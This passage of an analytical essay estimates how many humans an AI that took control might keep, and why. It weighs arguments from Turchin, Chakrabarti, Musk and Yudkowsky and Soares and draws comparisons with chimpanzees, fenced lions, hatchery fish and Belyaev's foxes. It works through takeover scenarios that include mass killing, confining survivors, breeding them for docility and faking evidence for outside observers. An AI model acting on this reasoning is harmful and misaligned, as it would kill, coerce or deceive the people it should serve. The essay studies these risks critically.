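The estimates differ so much because they use different safety margins, time spans, and assumptions about births and work. Only Smith tried to preserve a great deal of genetic variety, which largely explains why his number is hundreds of times larger than the others. An AI with plenty of resources might prefer a number like his, unless it treated the minimum as a cap, as the planners did for Mexican wolves. It could also apply the sixteenfold margin that Green and colleagues suggest for birds, which would turn 5,000 people into 80,000, or one in 100,000 of those now alive. Even if the critic's figure of a few thousand were wrong by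 a factor of ten or more in either direction, anyone alive today would have little chance of being included.

Managed breeding or stored embryos could further reduce the number of living people needed. If every couple had the same number of children, φ in Waples's formula would be zero and the effective size would be twice what it is when family sizes vary only by chance, so half as many people would be enough. Marin recommends taking along frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. With a large enough store, the living population would need very little genetic variety of its own.

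### Survival without skills

None of these genetic estimates depends on what the people know or how they govern themselves. Marin sets aside whether each generation could learn to run the ship, and assumes that it runs itself or needs only simple help. Marin and Beluffi's simulation does not consider whether the people who arrive can read when it counts a voyage as a complete success. Salotti lists the loss of know-how among the things that could destroy a settlement, but his calculation does not include it.

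## How many humans would each reason for keeping them require?

Whether a few thousand people would be enough depends on what the AI wanted them for. *Message to Any Future AI*, by the futurist Alexey Turchin (2021), gives the longest list of possible uses. Turchin addressed it to AIs, hoping a dangerous one would read it early in its development, and put the chance that such a message would work at about 1 per cent. He suggests that humans might help an AI reconstruct its own origins, do certain jobs, be worth trading to aliens, or have a use that nobody has thought of yet.

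Turchin adds up the benefits of keeping humans, subtracts the danger they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat, and argues that the result will always be positive. He concludes that any AI would be interested in keeping "some humans alive". But a positive total doesn't show that the AI would want to keep everyone, since the best number may be only a few thousand, as in the earlier example of a research sample.

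### Unknown future uses

Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) argues in an open letter to future AIs that keeping humans has option value. The letter updates one that Miller and three colleagues wrote in 2023. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers can expect to learn much more than it knows now. If it then found a use for humans, bringing them back might take more resources than keeping them would have. Turchin adds that sparing humanity leaves an AI able to destroy it later, whereas destroying humanity may be irreversible.

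An AI that doesn't know what it will want humans for can't know how many it will want, but it can keep a small group and let the group grow if the need arises. A population of 5,000 growing by 3 per cent a year would pass eight billion in about 480 years, which is a short delay for an AI that plans for millions of years. Keeping billions of people in readiness would be worthwhile only for a sudden, urgent use that required all of them.

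Regrowth wouldn't bring back the individuals who had died, or most of their languages and skills. If the AI thought these might matter, it could record them first. Turchin says each person holds a lot of unique information, which might take few resources to preserve by uploading and be almost impossible to reconstruct later. If an AI has to kill people, he recommends that it freeze or scan their brains so it can revive them later. Option value therefore gives an AI a reason to keep records of everybody and a living group of a few thousand, which is close to what the critic predicts.

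### Evidence about aliens

A superintelligence that expected to meet others in space would want to know what they might be like. Turchin suggests that it would run detailed simulations of human history, because this is the only known case of a species evolving high intelligence and building AI. The simulations could help it estimate how often intelligent life produces AIs and work out why humans have seen no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). An AI that destroyed humanity early on would have poorer data for these simulations.

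If an AI kept humans to study them, each additional person would quickly become less useful, because all humans share one evolutionary history. For an AI asking how intelligent species arise, eight billion people are a single case. Living people could also show it how evolved creatures behave, but a random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. Cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many people. The AI might also need only a generation or two to complete its study.

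Supporters of the argument reply that hostile aliens could threaten the AI's survival, so it would keep looking for clues about them for billions of years. But it would still have to compare further study of humans with other experiments, such as breeding new intelligent species or examining other AIs. If alien civilisations also tend to build AIs that replace them, studying other AIs would probably teach it more than studying humans.

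If simulated humans are conscious, an AI that reran history many times could create far more than eight billion of them. It would have no reason to make their lives longer or happier than the historical ones, and it could run the simulations from records of the original population without keeping any living humans.

### Curiosity

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok AI models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he hopes an AI built to understand the universe would keep humans because they are interesting (*Elon Musk*). Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated them, but "we actually have made protected zones for chimpanzees".

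The comparison is less comforting than he suggests. *Pan troglodytes*, the IUCN's assessment of the species (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), gives estimates for the four subspecies that add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 chimpanzees. Killing or capturing one is illegal in every country where they live, but poaching is still the greatest threat to most of them, and farms, mines and logging are taking over their forests. The assessors suspect that the population will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050. The western subspecies declined by more than 80 per cent in 25 years (Mongabay, *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent*, 2017). A later census put it at 52,800, and most of these animals live outside protected areas (climatechange.ie, *Sweeping census provides new population estimate for western chimpanzees*). The Great Apes Survival Partnership and the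 IUCN (2018) found that every great ape subspecies except the mountain gorilla was declining.

If an AI kept as many humans as there are chimpanzees, about one person in 20,000 would survive. If humanity shrank in the same proportion as chimpanzees have, at most about four billion people would be left. But human curiosity explains little about how many chimpanzees remain. Researchers follow a small number of chimpanzee communities, which average 35 members, and could learn most of what they want to know from a few thousand animals. The others survive because nobody has yet hunted them or cleared their forest, or because people who care about them have intervened.

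Musk hopes for something better than a protected zone. He argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all much alike, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. His argument compares keeping all of humanity with keeping none of it. A few thousand people would be enough to preserve humans as one type of intelligence among many, but an AI that wanted to watch a civilisation develop would have to keep a whole one, probably with some freedom.

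Patel's main objection was that an AI could turn humans into something more interesting, such as a million different varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that leaving humans alone is unlikely to be the best way to make the universe as interesting as possible. An AI might also rearrange human lives to make them more interesting to itself, in ways people would probably not enjoy. Mowshowitz notes that if the AI only wanted to know where humanity was going, the easiest answer to find would be "nowhere".

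*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* gives a reason for an AI with almost any goal to be curious. An AI becomes more capable by finding patterns in the world. According to the essay, it can't find new ones in its own simulations, because these only work out the consequences of what it already knows. Humanity is the richest known source of patterns that the AI didn't create. The AI should also interfere as little as possible, since its influence would contaminate what it was studying, much as AI-written text contaminates the training data for later AIs. This would require a whole society, left largely undisturbed.

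The premise about simulations is too strong. Chess programs have learned a great deal by playing against themselves, even though the rules already determine everything they could discover. Interference would spoil the AI's view of natural human behaviour, but that might not be what the AI most needed to learn about. One commenter asked how likely it was that a happy, undisturbed society would be the best source of novelty a superhuman mind could devise, and suggested that forced creative labour or a genetically engineered species might do better.

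Chakrabarti argues more directly for large numbers, on the grounds that a few people out of billions produce startling new ideas or works of art, and the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. Probability partly supports him. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person of a type that occurs once in a million births, an AI would need to keep about three million people. A group of 5,000 has only about a 0.5 per cent chance. If the group stayed the same size and people lived to 80, it would need about 48,000 years to produce three million births.

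A patient AI could wait that long, or it could look for the relevant genes in its records and produce such people deliberately. Rare talent also depends on teachers, rivals and institutions, which are harder to store than genes, so a few thousand people couldn't replace a large society as a source of it. The more serious difficulty is that a superintelligence might have no use for human insights. AI systems are already solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and something that thinks far better than humans may already have had the ideas that are new to them.

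### Humans as trade goods

If the AI met aliens or other AIs, it might gain something by offering them humans. Turchin suggests that it could trade information about humanity or sell surviving humans to an AI that cared about them. Chakrabarti imagines it showing visitors the Earth as a garden, with human culture as "an exquisite ornament".

Most trade in humans, or in information about them, would require few people. The AI could copy the information as often as it liked, and a buyer who wanted living humans could breed them from a small group, as laboratories bred axolotls descended from 34 animals. Rarity might also raise the price. Displaying Earth as a living garden would require a healthy planet, but only a few towns of people.

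A buyer who cared about individual people might pay for each life, which would give the AI a reason to keep everyone until the sale. But it might also refuse to pay, for fear of encouraging other AIs to take hostages. The AI would also have to keep people for an unknown time, for buyers who might not exist.

### Workers and backups

Turchin's examples of human work include sorting rubbish, where bodies that repair and reproduce themselves might be useful, though he admits that nanotechnology could do it more efficiently. He also thinks an early AI might use human brains as energy-efficient computers, or run uploaded humans as parts of its own mind. An AI with enough work for humans would want as many as possible, but its machines could probably do the same jobs with fewer resources. Uploading would further reduce the number of different people needed, because the AI could copy one excellent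 worker a million times.

A more specialised job for humans would be to act as the AI's backup. A solar storm or a fault common to all its systems might disable its machines without harming people, who could then repair and restart them. The number needed depends on the repairs. A few dozen trained people could replace parts and turn on a power station. Salotti's estimate of 110 Mars settlers gives a rough idea of the smallest group that could support itself with good equipment. Making advanced computer chips from scratch would take a much larger society, because modern chip factories depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. The AI would also want several separate groups for safety.

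A superintelligence could protect itself more simply, for instance by keeping sealed spare machines in many places, including other planets. People would also be a risky backup. If the AI bred or trained them to be perfectly obedient, they might lose the ability to improvise that made them useful in an emergency. If it left them independent, they might refuse to turn it back on. That risk would give an AI that relied on free people a reason to treat them well, but a stronger reason not to rely on them at all.

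### A living Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock proposed a reason for AIs to protect the whole living world in his 2019 book *Novacene*. Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the Earth habitable. He expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than humans and to see humans much as humans see plants. But he thought they would need a cool planet as much as humans do. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and life helps keep the Earth cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Electronic life would therefore want to keep organic life going.

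Regulating the climate would require no humans. Plants, plankton and microbes remove carbon dioxide from the air, as they did long before people existed, and people now add more. An AI that cared about the climate would protect forests and oceans, and humans would benefit only if it didn't object to their living there too.

A superintelligence might not need the forests either. It could shade the Earth with mirrors in space or move its computers off the planet. Musk told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years. Mowshowitz rejects that date, and he may well be right, but the Sun will take hundreds of millions of years to brighten noticeably, so an AI planning on that timescale would have plenty of time to move.

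### Property

If there were several powerful AIs, they might want a rule against taking one another's property. Chakrabarti argues that an AI that seized what humans own would give the others reason to fear for their own possessions. An AI that left humans their property would show that it could be trusted in trade.

A rule against robbing people would protect them whether or not they were individually useful. An AI would benefit from being known to keep the rule, and even one robbery could damage that reputation. Keeping a small reserve of humans would not preserve it, because an AI that robbed eight billion people and spared a few thousand would have broken the rule almost as badly as one that robbed everybody. The rule would protect everyone who owned enough to live on, and through them their families. It would do less for people who own almost nothing, because they could starve without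 any theft if AIs outbid them for food and land.

AIs could also agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. European governments enforced contracts among their own citizens while settlers took land from the peoples of the Americas and Australia. Such a rule can be stable as long as everyone knows whom it covers. Humans would be safer if the AIs found it hard to draw the line, for example because AIs existed at every level of ability and the weaker ones feared being next. Chakrabarti also allows for an AI certain to dominate all the others, which would gain little from such a rule.

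### Good conduct before an unseen audience

Even an AI with no equals on Earth might worry about what others elsewhere would think of it. The essay on why an ASI might preserve the species that made it develops this argument in the most detail. It starts from a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which some civilisations spread quickly through space. In this model, humans see no sign of them because they are rare and the light from their expansion hasn't reached Earth yet. If the model is right, an AI from Earth should expect to meet others eventually, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years.

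Those others might be more powerful than the AI, and they might judge it by how it had treated its makers. If it had destroyed its makers, the others might see it as a threat and attack it or shut it out of their alliances. Even if the AI isn't sure that anyone is out there, it would have reason to keep humans if it thinks the possible loss outweighs the resources they would use.

Suppose that preserving humanity takes a share C of the AI's resources. A good reputation would be worth a share R if the AI met observers who rewarded restraint, and it gives this a probability q. It gives a probability h to meeting observers who would penalise restraint by the same amount, perhaps because they respected only ruthlessness. Preserving humanity is then worthwhile if

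(q − h)·R > C

If C is a billionth and R is a tenth, q needs to exceed h by only one in a hundred million. It is still hard to be sure that q is larger than h at all, because nobody knows much about the values of hypothetical aliens. The essay's answer is that killing humanity is irreversible, so an AI that doesn't know what its audience wants should hold back. This is reasonable advice, but it supports restraint only while the AI remains uncertain.

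### Three ways of deciding

The strength of this motive depends on the AI's decision theory, the principle by which it chooses between actions. The progenitors essay considers three.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that will have the best effects. An AI that followed it would spare humans only if it expected this to bring about something it wanted, such as a treaty with aliens who learned what it had done. If nobody could ever find out, it would have no reason to spare them. Otherwise, it would keep only as many people as it needed to satisfy the observers it expected to meet.

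Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. An AI might regard its own restraint as a sign that it was the kind that gets along with others and survives. According to the essay, the reasoning could also go the other way. If ruthless AIs tend to survive, killing humanity would be good news about the AI's prospects. The theory doesn't imply any particular number of humans until the AI has decided which kind of AI does well. If it decides that restrained ones do, discovering that it had killed all but a few thousand humans would be bad news.

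Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if you were deciding for every agent that reasons in the same way. The essay argues that this gives an AI the strongest motive to preserve humanity. Two AIs in distant galaxies might reason alike and one day meet, with one turning out to be much stronger. Because they reason alike, neither can plan to destroy weaker parties while expecting the other to spare them. If their reasoning leads them to destroy weaker parties whenever it pays, the weaker AI will be destroyed. If it leads them to spare weaker parties, each gives up a little to look after its makers, but neither has to fear being the weaker one.

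On this reasoning, a small remnant would be a poor way to keep the bargain. An AI would hardly want a stronger AI to preserve only a millionth of it, so it shouldn't do that to its own makers. But the two AIs could protect themselves equally well with a narrower policy that spares only weaker agents that reason as they do, which would leave humans out. A 2022 essay by Soares similarly argues that a better decision theory doesn't make an AI generous to those who have nothing to offer it. The case for the bargain therefore depends on AIs that can't or don't distinguish humans from agents that reason as they do.

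### Would a small reserve make a good impression?

If observers checked only whether the AI's makers still existed, a few thousand people would be enough. But an untrustworthy AI could keep that many for appearances, using a tiny share of its resources. The progenitors essay therefore argues that generosity is the better signal of trustworthiness, and generosity could require a large and flourishing society.

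A signal generally separates the trustworthy from the untrustworthy only if it requires a sacrifice too large for the untrustworthy to make. Keeping even today's population may be too small a sacrifice. If keeping eight billion people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, keeping them happy might not take much more. Turchin asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. An AI that wanted its generosity to require a large sacrifice would have to let humanity grow enormously.

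The AI could also waste resources in some other way, such as building a vast monument, but observers would learn less from that. They would want to know how it treats weaker creatures it could destroy, and its treatment of humans is direct evidence. A selfish AI that wanted a good reputation might behave just as well. Observers looking for a reliable partner might not mind, as long as they expected its reasons for behaving well to last.

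An audience that cares about restraint would also consider how the AI arrived at its human population. Anyone who learned that the AI had reduced billions of people to a small reserve would see evidence of mass killing, and the survivors would make that evidence harder to deny. Such an audience therefore gives the AI a strong reason not to kill people who already exist. It gives the AI less reason to avoid a slow decline in births, which the AI could present as the humans' own choice.

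The AI might try to hide how many people there had once been. Chakrabarti points out that aliens could have picked up human broadcasts, which have been leaving Earth for decades, or could already be watching the planet. They might therefore be able to tell a thriving civilisation from the remains of a destroyed one, or from humans the AI had recreated shortly before the meeting.

### Faked evidence and direct inspection

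The number of humans is easier to check from a distance than their happiness, and an AI that could fake their contentment would not need to make them content. It might even kill everyone and make up the evidence, as the progenitors essay admits. Other AIs would expect this and might stop asking for evidence, which would remove any reason to keep humans for show.

The essay replies that an AI that treated humans well would want to prove it, and could invite visitors or keep hard-to-forge records. It concedes that this is one of the argument's weaker parts. Visitors would help most, because it would be difficult to coach people who could speak freely and travel. A large society with many independent witnesses would also be harder to fake than a small reserve. But if the only observers were light-years away, the AI might have little to fear from them until they were close enough to visit, and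 it could use that time to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different problem. AIs might not have to judge each other by past behaviour, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds. They could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or two AIs could jointly build a third that both trusted to represent them. If that worked, an AI could prove both that it would keep its promises to other AIs and that it didn't care about humans, and the other AIs might be perfectly satisfied.

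The progenitors essay answers that an AI would be unwise to open its mind to aliens it didn't know, because they might be more advanced and could exploit what they saw while hiding their own intentions. The AI could instead show them preserved humans as evidence, without exposing itself. This is plausible for a first meeting, but less so for a long relationship, in which both sides would have time to develop safer methods of inspection. Even at a first meeting, the aliens might prefer to see how the AI had treated other AIs.

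They might also be indifferent to humans. The essay compares humanity to honeybees, which people find useful but don't consider when they negotiate with one another. It offers a counterexample in Australia's opposition to Japanese whaling, but that dispute over the treatment of animals was minor, and the two countries remained close partners.

Turchin and Chakrabarti both suggest that an AI might suspect it was living in a computer simulation built to test it. Whoever ran the simulation would be a better-informed audience, because they could examine everything in it, including whether people were really happy, so faking would be pointless. Turchin describes Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal to encourage this suspicion. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated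 humanity. A real hostile AI couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

In this case, the people who make the promise can choose how many humans the AI must keep. They could demand that it spare everyone, or that it give humanity a fixed share of its resources, and an AI that kept only a few thousand people would fail the test. But the threat works only if the AI believes that humans in some other version of events would build a friendly superintelligence, that this superintelligence would keep their promise, and that it could simulate a hostile AI accurately enough. Turchin notes that a hostile AI might doubt all three. It might also suspect that somebody else was running the simulation and wanted it to do something quite different.

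### The reasons compared

The numbers below assume that the AI doesn't care about humans and that the reason is otherwise sound.

| Reason | Number implied | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown future uses | Records of everyone and a few thousand people | A small group could grow again if needed |
| Evidence about aliens | Records, perhaps with a sample of thousands | All humans are one case of evolution |
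| Curiosity | Anything from a sample to a whole society | Something else might be more interesting |
| Rare human insights | Millions or billions | A superintelligence may not need them |
| Trade goods | Records or a breeding group, but everyone if buyers pay for each life | There may be no buyers |
| Backup | Several groups of hundreds or thousands, but far more to rebuild industry | Spare machines would be more reliable |
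| Work | As many as possible, or none | Machines would probably use fewer resources |
| A living Earth | None | Other organisms do the cooling |
| Property norms | Everyone who owns enough to live on, and their families | AIs could limit the rule to themselves |
| Good conduct | A few thousand if observers check only for survival, everyone if they judge restraint | Observers may be absent, indifferent or easy to fool |

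## Would the people kept be confined or altered?

An AI that had decided how many people to keep might confine them, either because it wanted the land they live on or because it saw them as a threat. It might also alter them if it preferred people who were more useful or easier to keep than those alive now. Altering them deliberately would take more effort than confining them, but confinement alone might change them, since captivity changes animals even when nobody intends it to.

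### Housing people in space

Turchin estimates that keeping people alive away from the Earth would take 10 tonnes of space habitat per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for all of humanity. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, 60 billion times as much, and he estimates that it makes up half of the easily available solid material in the inner solar system. Housing everyone would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that material. The millionth of an AI's resources that he asks for would be about 100,000 times that amount.

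The figure of 10 tonnes is optimistic. Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which he describes as 300 tonnes for six people, or 50 tonnes each, and assumes that an AI could build more efficiently. But the station relies on deliveries of food and spare parts, and its crews go home after a few months. In a 1975 NASA design study, a permanent colony for 10,000 people had a mass of about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes each. Nearly all of that was radiation shielding.

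| | 10 tonnes each | 50 tonnes each | 1,000 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | 50,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes | 5 million tonnes |
| 8 billion people | 80 billion tonnes | 400 billion tonnes | 8 trillion tonnes |
| Share of the Earth's mass needed for 8 billion | 1 in 75 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 750 million |

Even at 1,000 tonnes per person, humanity would need less than a billionth of the material Turchin counts, so a hundredfold error would not change his conclusion. He leaves out the energy, time and computing needed for construction, but expects these to be very small for a superintelligence too.

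For a small group, Turchin suggests a single base of several thousand tonnes or less. At 10 tonnes per person, it would hold several hundred people, fewer than the critic's few thousand. Turchin thinks information about humans would need only several milligrams of material, which could store exabytes of data. One exabyte divided among eight billion people is 125 megabytes each. That is enough for a compressed copy of a person's genes and many of their letters, but far too little for a detailed scan of their brain.

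These figures make it more likely that an AI would keep many people, but less likely that it would leave them on the Earth. Housing everybody takes so little material that an AI with even a slight use for billions of people could spare it. Leaving them on the Earth ties up about 750 billion tonnes of material per person. Turchin says this uses far more resources than any other strategy, and thinks that even a benevolent AI might take the planet apart if it was in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures around the Sun that captures most of its light.

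He still recommends that AIs preserve the Earth, partly because lifting material out of its gravity takes a lot of energy, which makes asteroids easier to mine. But this would protect the planet only for a while. Pulling the whole Earth apart would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in a week, and an AI with a Dyson sphere could collect that much. He also argues that the Earth may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and so worth keeping for the information it contains, but an AI could record much of that information before taking the planet apart.

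Moving people would be harder than housing them. Lifting one person clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American home uses in a month, and rockets need many times more. At 100 people per rocket, moving everyone would take 80 million launches, or about 220 years at a thousand launches a day, while moving 5,000 people would take 50 launches. An AI in a hurry to use the Earth's material might therefore take a few thousand people and abandon the rest, even if it could easily have housed them all. A more patient AI, or one with something better than rockets, would have less reason to leave people behind.

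### Fences around lions

An AI that left the Earth intact could still fence people into part of it. Conservationists have argued about whether fencing animals in is worth the money, most heatedly over African lions.

The ecologist Craig Packer and his colleagues compared lions in fenced and unfenced reserves in a 2013 article, *Large carnivore conservation*. They found that fenced reserves could spend about $500 per square kilometre a year and keep lions at 80 per cent of the density the land could support, while unfenced reserves needed more than $2,000 to reach 50 per cent. They expected every fenced population to stay near the land's limit for a century, but fewer than half of the unfenced ones to stay above a tenth of that limit for the next 20 to 40 years. Fences help by keeping lions apart from herders and their cattle.

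Creel, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Conserving large populations of lions*, objected that Packer's team had measured how densely the lions lived instead of how many there were. The typical fenced reserve covered 399 square kilometres, about one-eleventh the area of the typical unfenced one, and many held few lions. By the original measure, 29 lions in ten fenced reserves could count as ten successes, while 640 lions in Tanzania's enormous Selous reserve would count as a failure.

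Fenced reserves also received far more money and attention. Their median budget was $1,900 per square kilometre, compared with $251 for unfenced reserves. Managers had moved lions into 56 per cent of the fenced populations, often repeatedly, and into none of the unfenced ones. In the smaller fenced reserves, lion density averaged 154 per cent of what the land was supposed to support. When Creel and colleagues left out the overcrowded populations and allowed for spending, they could no longer detect any effect of fences on density. Unfenced reserves conserved many more lions per dollar. Fences also cut off migration routes, and poachers turn the wire into snares.

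Packer, Swanson and colleagues (2013) stood by their conclusions in *The case for fencing remains intact*. They replied that simply counting lions leaves out how important top predators are to each ecosystem, and that their critics had analysed only some of the fenced reserves and had not fully examined the cost per lion.

Much of this dispute is about what the money is for. Someone who wants lions in a particular place, without trouble for the neighbours, has a good reason to build a fence. But if the aim is to have as many lions as possible, it is probably better to look after large open areas, where the animals feed themselves and find their own mates. An AI that benefited from having many humans would be in a similar position. If it wanted only a few, it could more easily accept the extra work of enclosing them.

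A fence would also do less for humans than for lions, which it helps protect from people with guns and poison. A single AI in control of the world would have nobody to protect its humans from, so a fence would mainly protect the AI's land and machines from the humans.

### Would free people be a threat?

The critic thinks humans would never accept an AI's rule and would keep looking for ways to overthrow it, for instance by building another AI. On Earth they would have an advantage, because people need only water, food and shelter, while machines depend on long supply chains that rebels could disrupt. In a space habitat, the AI could respond to a revolt by shutting off the air or releasing sedatives.

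Turchin thinks violence is a poor way for an AI to protect itself. He is most worried about a young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but humans could still switch off. Being switched off would be about a billion times worse for it than going without the atoms in human bodies, so it would care much more about human resistance than about raw materials. An attempt at mass killing would provoke that resistance, so Turchin argues that the AI would do better to cooperate with people, perhaps by selling them treatments for ageing. Once no human weapon could reach its infrastructure, it would have no need to kill anyone.

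The same reasoning applies to confinement. Rounding up billions of people would provoke almost as much resistance as trying to kill them, and an AI strong enough to do it safely would have little to fear from them. The exception is that they might build a rival AI, which could threaten even an AI that no human weapon could harm. But the rival would start far behind, and the existing AI could deny people the chips they would need while letting them live where they liked.

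The AI's desire for land and materials is harder to satisfy without moving people. If it wanted the whole planet, it would have to put the people it kept somewhere else, even if they were harmless.

### Changes that nobody intends

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who suggested that AIs might treat humans as people treat wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets. People mostly leave wildlife alone, but they have bred cattle, horses and dogs to be quite different from their wild ancestors. Some of this change can begin unplanned, because the animals that do best in captivity are not always those that would have done best in the wild.

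The best evidence comes from steelhead, rainbow trout that spend part of their lives at sea. *Hatchery Stocking for Restoring Wild Populations* (Araki, 2008) summarises studies that Araki and his colleagues published in 2007 on the Hood River in Oregon, where hatcheries had released young steelhead for years. Returning adults had to pass through a trap at a dam near the river's mouth to reach their spawning grounds, so biologists could take a scale or a piece of fin from almost every fish. The team used DNA from more than 15,000 of them to match adults to their parents over up to three generations.

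Hatchery fish generally left fewer adult offspring than wild fish spawning in the same river. Hatchery fish with two wild parents left 85 per cent as many, and those with one wild and one hatchery-raised parent left 38 per cent as many. Fish from an older stock, which came from elsewhere and had spent about ten generations in hatcheries, left 8 per cent as many in the winter population and 33 per cent as many in the summer one.

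A fish that grew up in a tank may do badly in a river whatever its genes. To separate the effect of genes from that of upbringing, the team compared two groups raised in the same hatchery at the same time. One group had two wild parents, and the other had one wild parent and one that had grown up in the hatchery. The second group left 55 per cent as many offspring as the first. Since both had the same upbringing, the difference was most likely genetic.

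Araki combined these results with studies of other salmon and trout, and fitted the curve e^(−0.375t) to the fishes' success in the wild after t generations in a hatchery. The curve falls by about 31 per cent per generation, slightly less than the 37.5 per cent he estimates. At that rate, the fishes' success would still halve in about two generations.

Later research has confirmed that hatchery fish do worse in the wild, but not always for genetic reasons. *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014) combined 51 estimates from six studies of four species. Even fish from recently founded local hatchery stocks averaged only half the reproductive success of wild fish. In two of the rivers, though, a hatchery fish's success did not detectably depend on whether its parents were wild or hatchery-raised. In one of these, hatchery fish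 did badly partly because the males tended to return from the sea younger and more of the fish spawned too far downstream. Most of the studies were too small to detect anything but large differences.

The damage may not last long once the animals are free. Dayan, Sard and colleagues (2024), in *A single generation in the wild increases fitness*, studied Chinook salmon in an Oregon river, where the wild-born offspring of hatchery fish produced 1.8 times as many adult offspring as hatchery fish did, and nearly as many as other wild-born salmon. *Domestication‐Admixed Atlantic Salmon (Salmo salar) Establish a Productive Population in the Wild* describes a thriving population in Norway's river Guddal, even though its fish had on average 37 per cent domesticated ancestry. However, Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool* reported that in Oregon's Hood River, wild-born steelhead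 with two hatchery-raised parents had only 37 per cent of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents. Dayan, Sard and colleagues note that a re-analysis of the Hood River data could not rule out there being no difference.

A keeper with no plans to release its animals might welcome these changes. According to *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster*, the offspring of hatchery steelhead survive worse in the wild than the offspring of wild fish but grow faster in the hatchery. That suggests they are adapting to captivity rather than simply deteriorating.

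Bodies can also change without any change in the genes. *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* found that a captive-bred carnivorous marsupial had developed a shorter, wider skull and a different brain volume, and lists uniform food and lack of space among the possible causes. Conservation breeders try to prevent such changes. *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* explains that they avoid deliberate selection and imitate natural conditions but cannot fully reproduce the wild.

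Humans would probably change more slowly than steelhead. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs, and nearly all of them would normally die before adulthood, so a hatchery that saves most of the young greatly changes which fish survive. Most human children already survive, and many people live in very sheltered conditions. Human generations are also longer, and ten of them take about 280 years.

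Human culture could change much faster. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* reports that zoo breeding programmes have traditionally concentrated on genetic diversity and disease prevention, although the success of a release may also depend on the animals' natural behaviour. An AI that concentrated on people's genes in the same way could let their languages disappear in two or three generations.

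### Breeding for tameness

Domestication adds deliberate choice to these accidental changes. If a farmer breeds only from the calmest animals, and calmness is partly inherited, the next generation will be calmer.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms. His team tested how young foxes reacted to people and bred only the tamest, usually less than a fifth. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Such pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears or patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Critics later pointed out that farmers had been breeding the foxes' ancestors for decades and that some of these traits were already present, so wild foxes might have taken longer to tame.

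Breeders can predict the effect of selection with a simple equation:

R = h²·S

S is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average, h² is the share of this advantage that their offspring inherit, and R is how far the offspring are above the old average. If an AI let only the most docile fifth of people have children, and docility follows a bell curve, the parents would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. With an h² of 0.3, a plausible value for a personality trait, each generation would be 0.42 standard deviations more docile than the last. After ten generations, the average person would be more docile than all but about one in 75,000 people today.

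Progress would probably slow down before then, as the population used up its genetic variety. Each couple would also need ten children to keep the population steady. But an AI could choose among embryos or edit their genes instead of breeding people the way foxes were bred. It could start by bringing up children to obey it, which would take one generation instead of ten.

Tamer people would need less guarding, so an AI might keep more of them. In the earlier model of a keeper, breeding out a danger of 99 units per person would raise the best number of people to keep from about 1,500 back to 3,800, as long as the breeding took few resources. If people were useful for labour, an AI that would otherwise keep no one might keep billions if it tamed them.

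### Edited humans

Almost any keeper would like docility in humans, but an AI might have much stranger preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves humans but edits out music or loneliness. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI is unlikely to have any such urge to preserve humans, and that humans would not do well under one that did.

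Their reason is that people are selective about which parts of nature they preserve, and an AI could be just as selective about humans. Many people admire the panda, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct. Many would be happy if malaria-carrying mosquitoes went extinct too.

The comparison with parasites that people might re-engineer is a little weak, because parasites cause terrible pain and music doesn't hurt anyone. But people have bred dogs with flat faces and very short legs largely because they like the look of them, so a keeper doesn't need a moral reason to alter what it keeps. An AI that valued humans only for their usefulness would remove music or loneliness only if people were more useful without them.

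*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes humans altered for a specific purpose. In its "race" ending, an American company continues to develop an AI despite signs that it can't be trusted. AIs eventually take control, kill almost everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors. They store human genomes and brain scans, and later engineer creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. These creatures sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of what the AIs are doing and enthusiastically approving of it.

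The creatures exist because they satisfy one of the AI's drives. An AI that learned in training to seek human approval might still want it after taking power, but it would have no reason to prefer people who could disapprove. An AI that wants one human trait may be able to make something with more of it than any human has. The story isn't evidence that anything like this will happen, but it applies the symmetry argument to a more realistic goal, since developers do train AI models partly on human approval.

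### Which uses need unaltered people?

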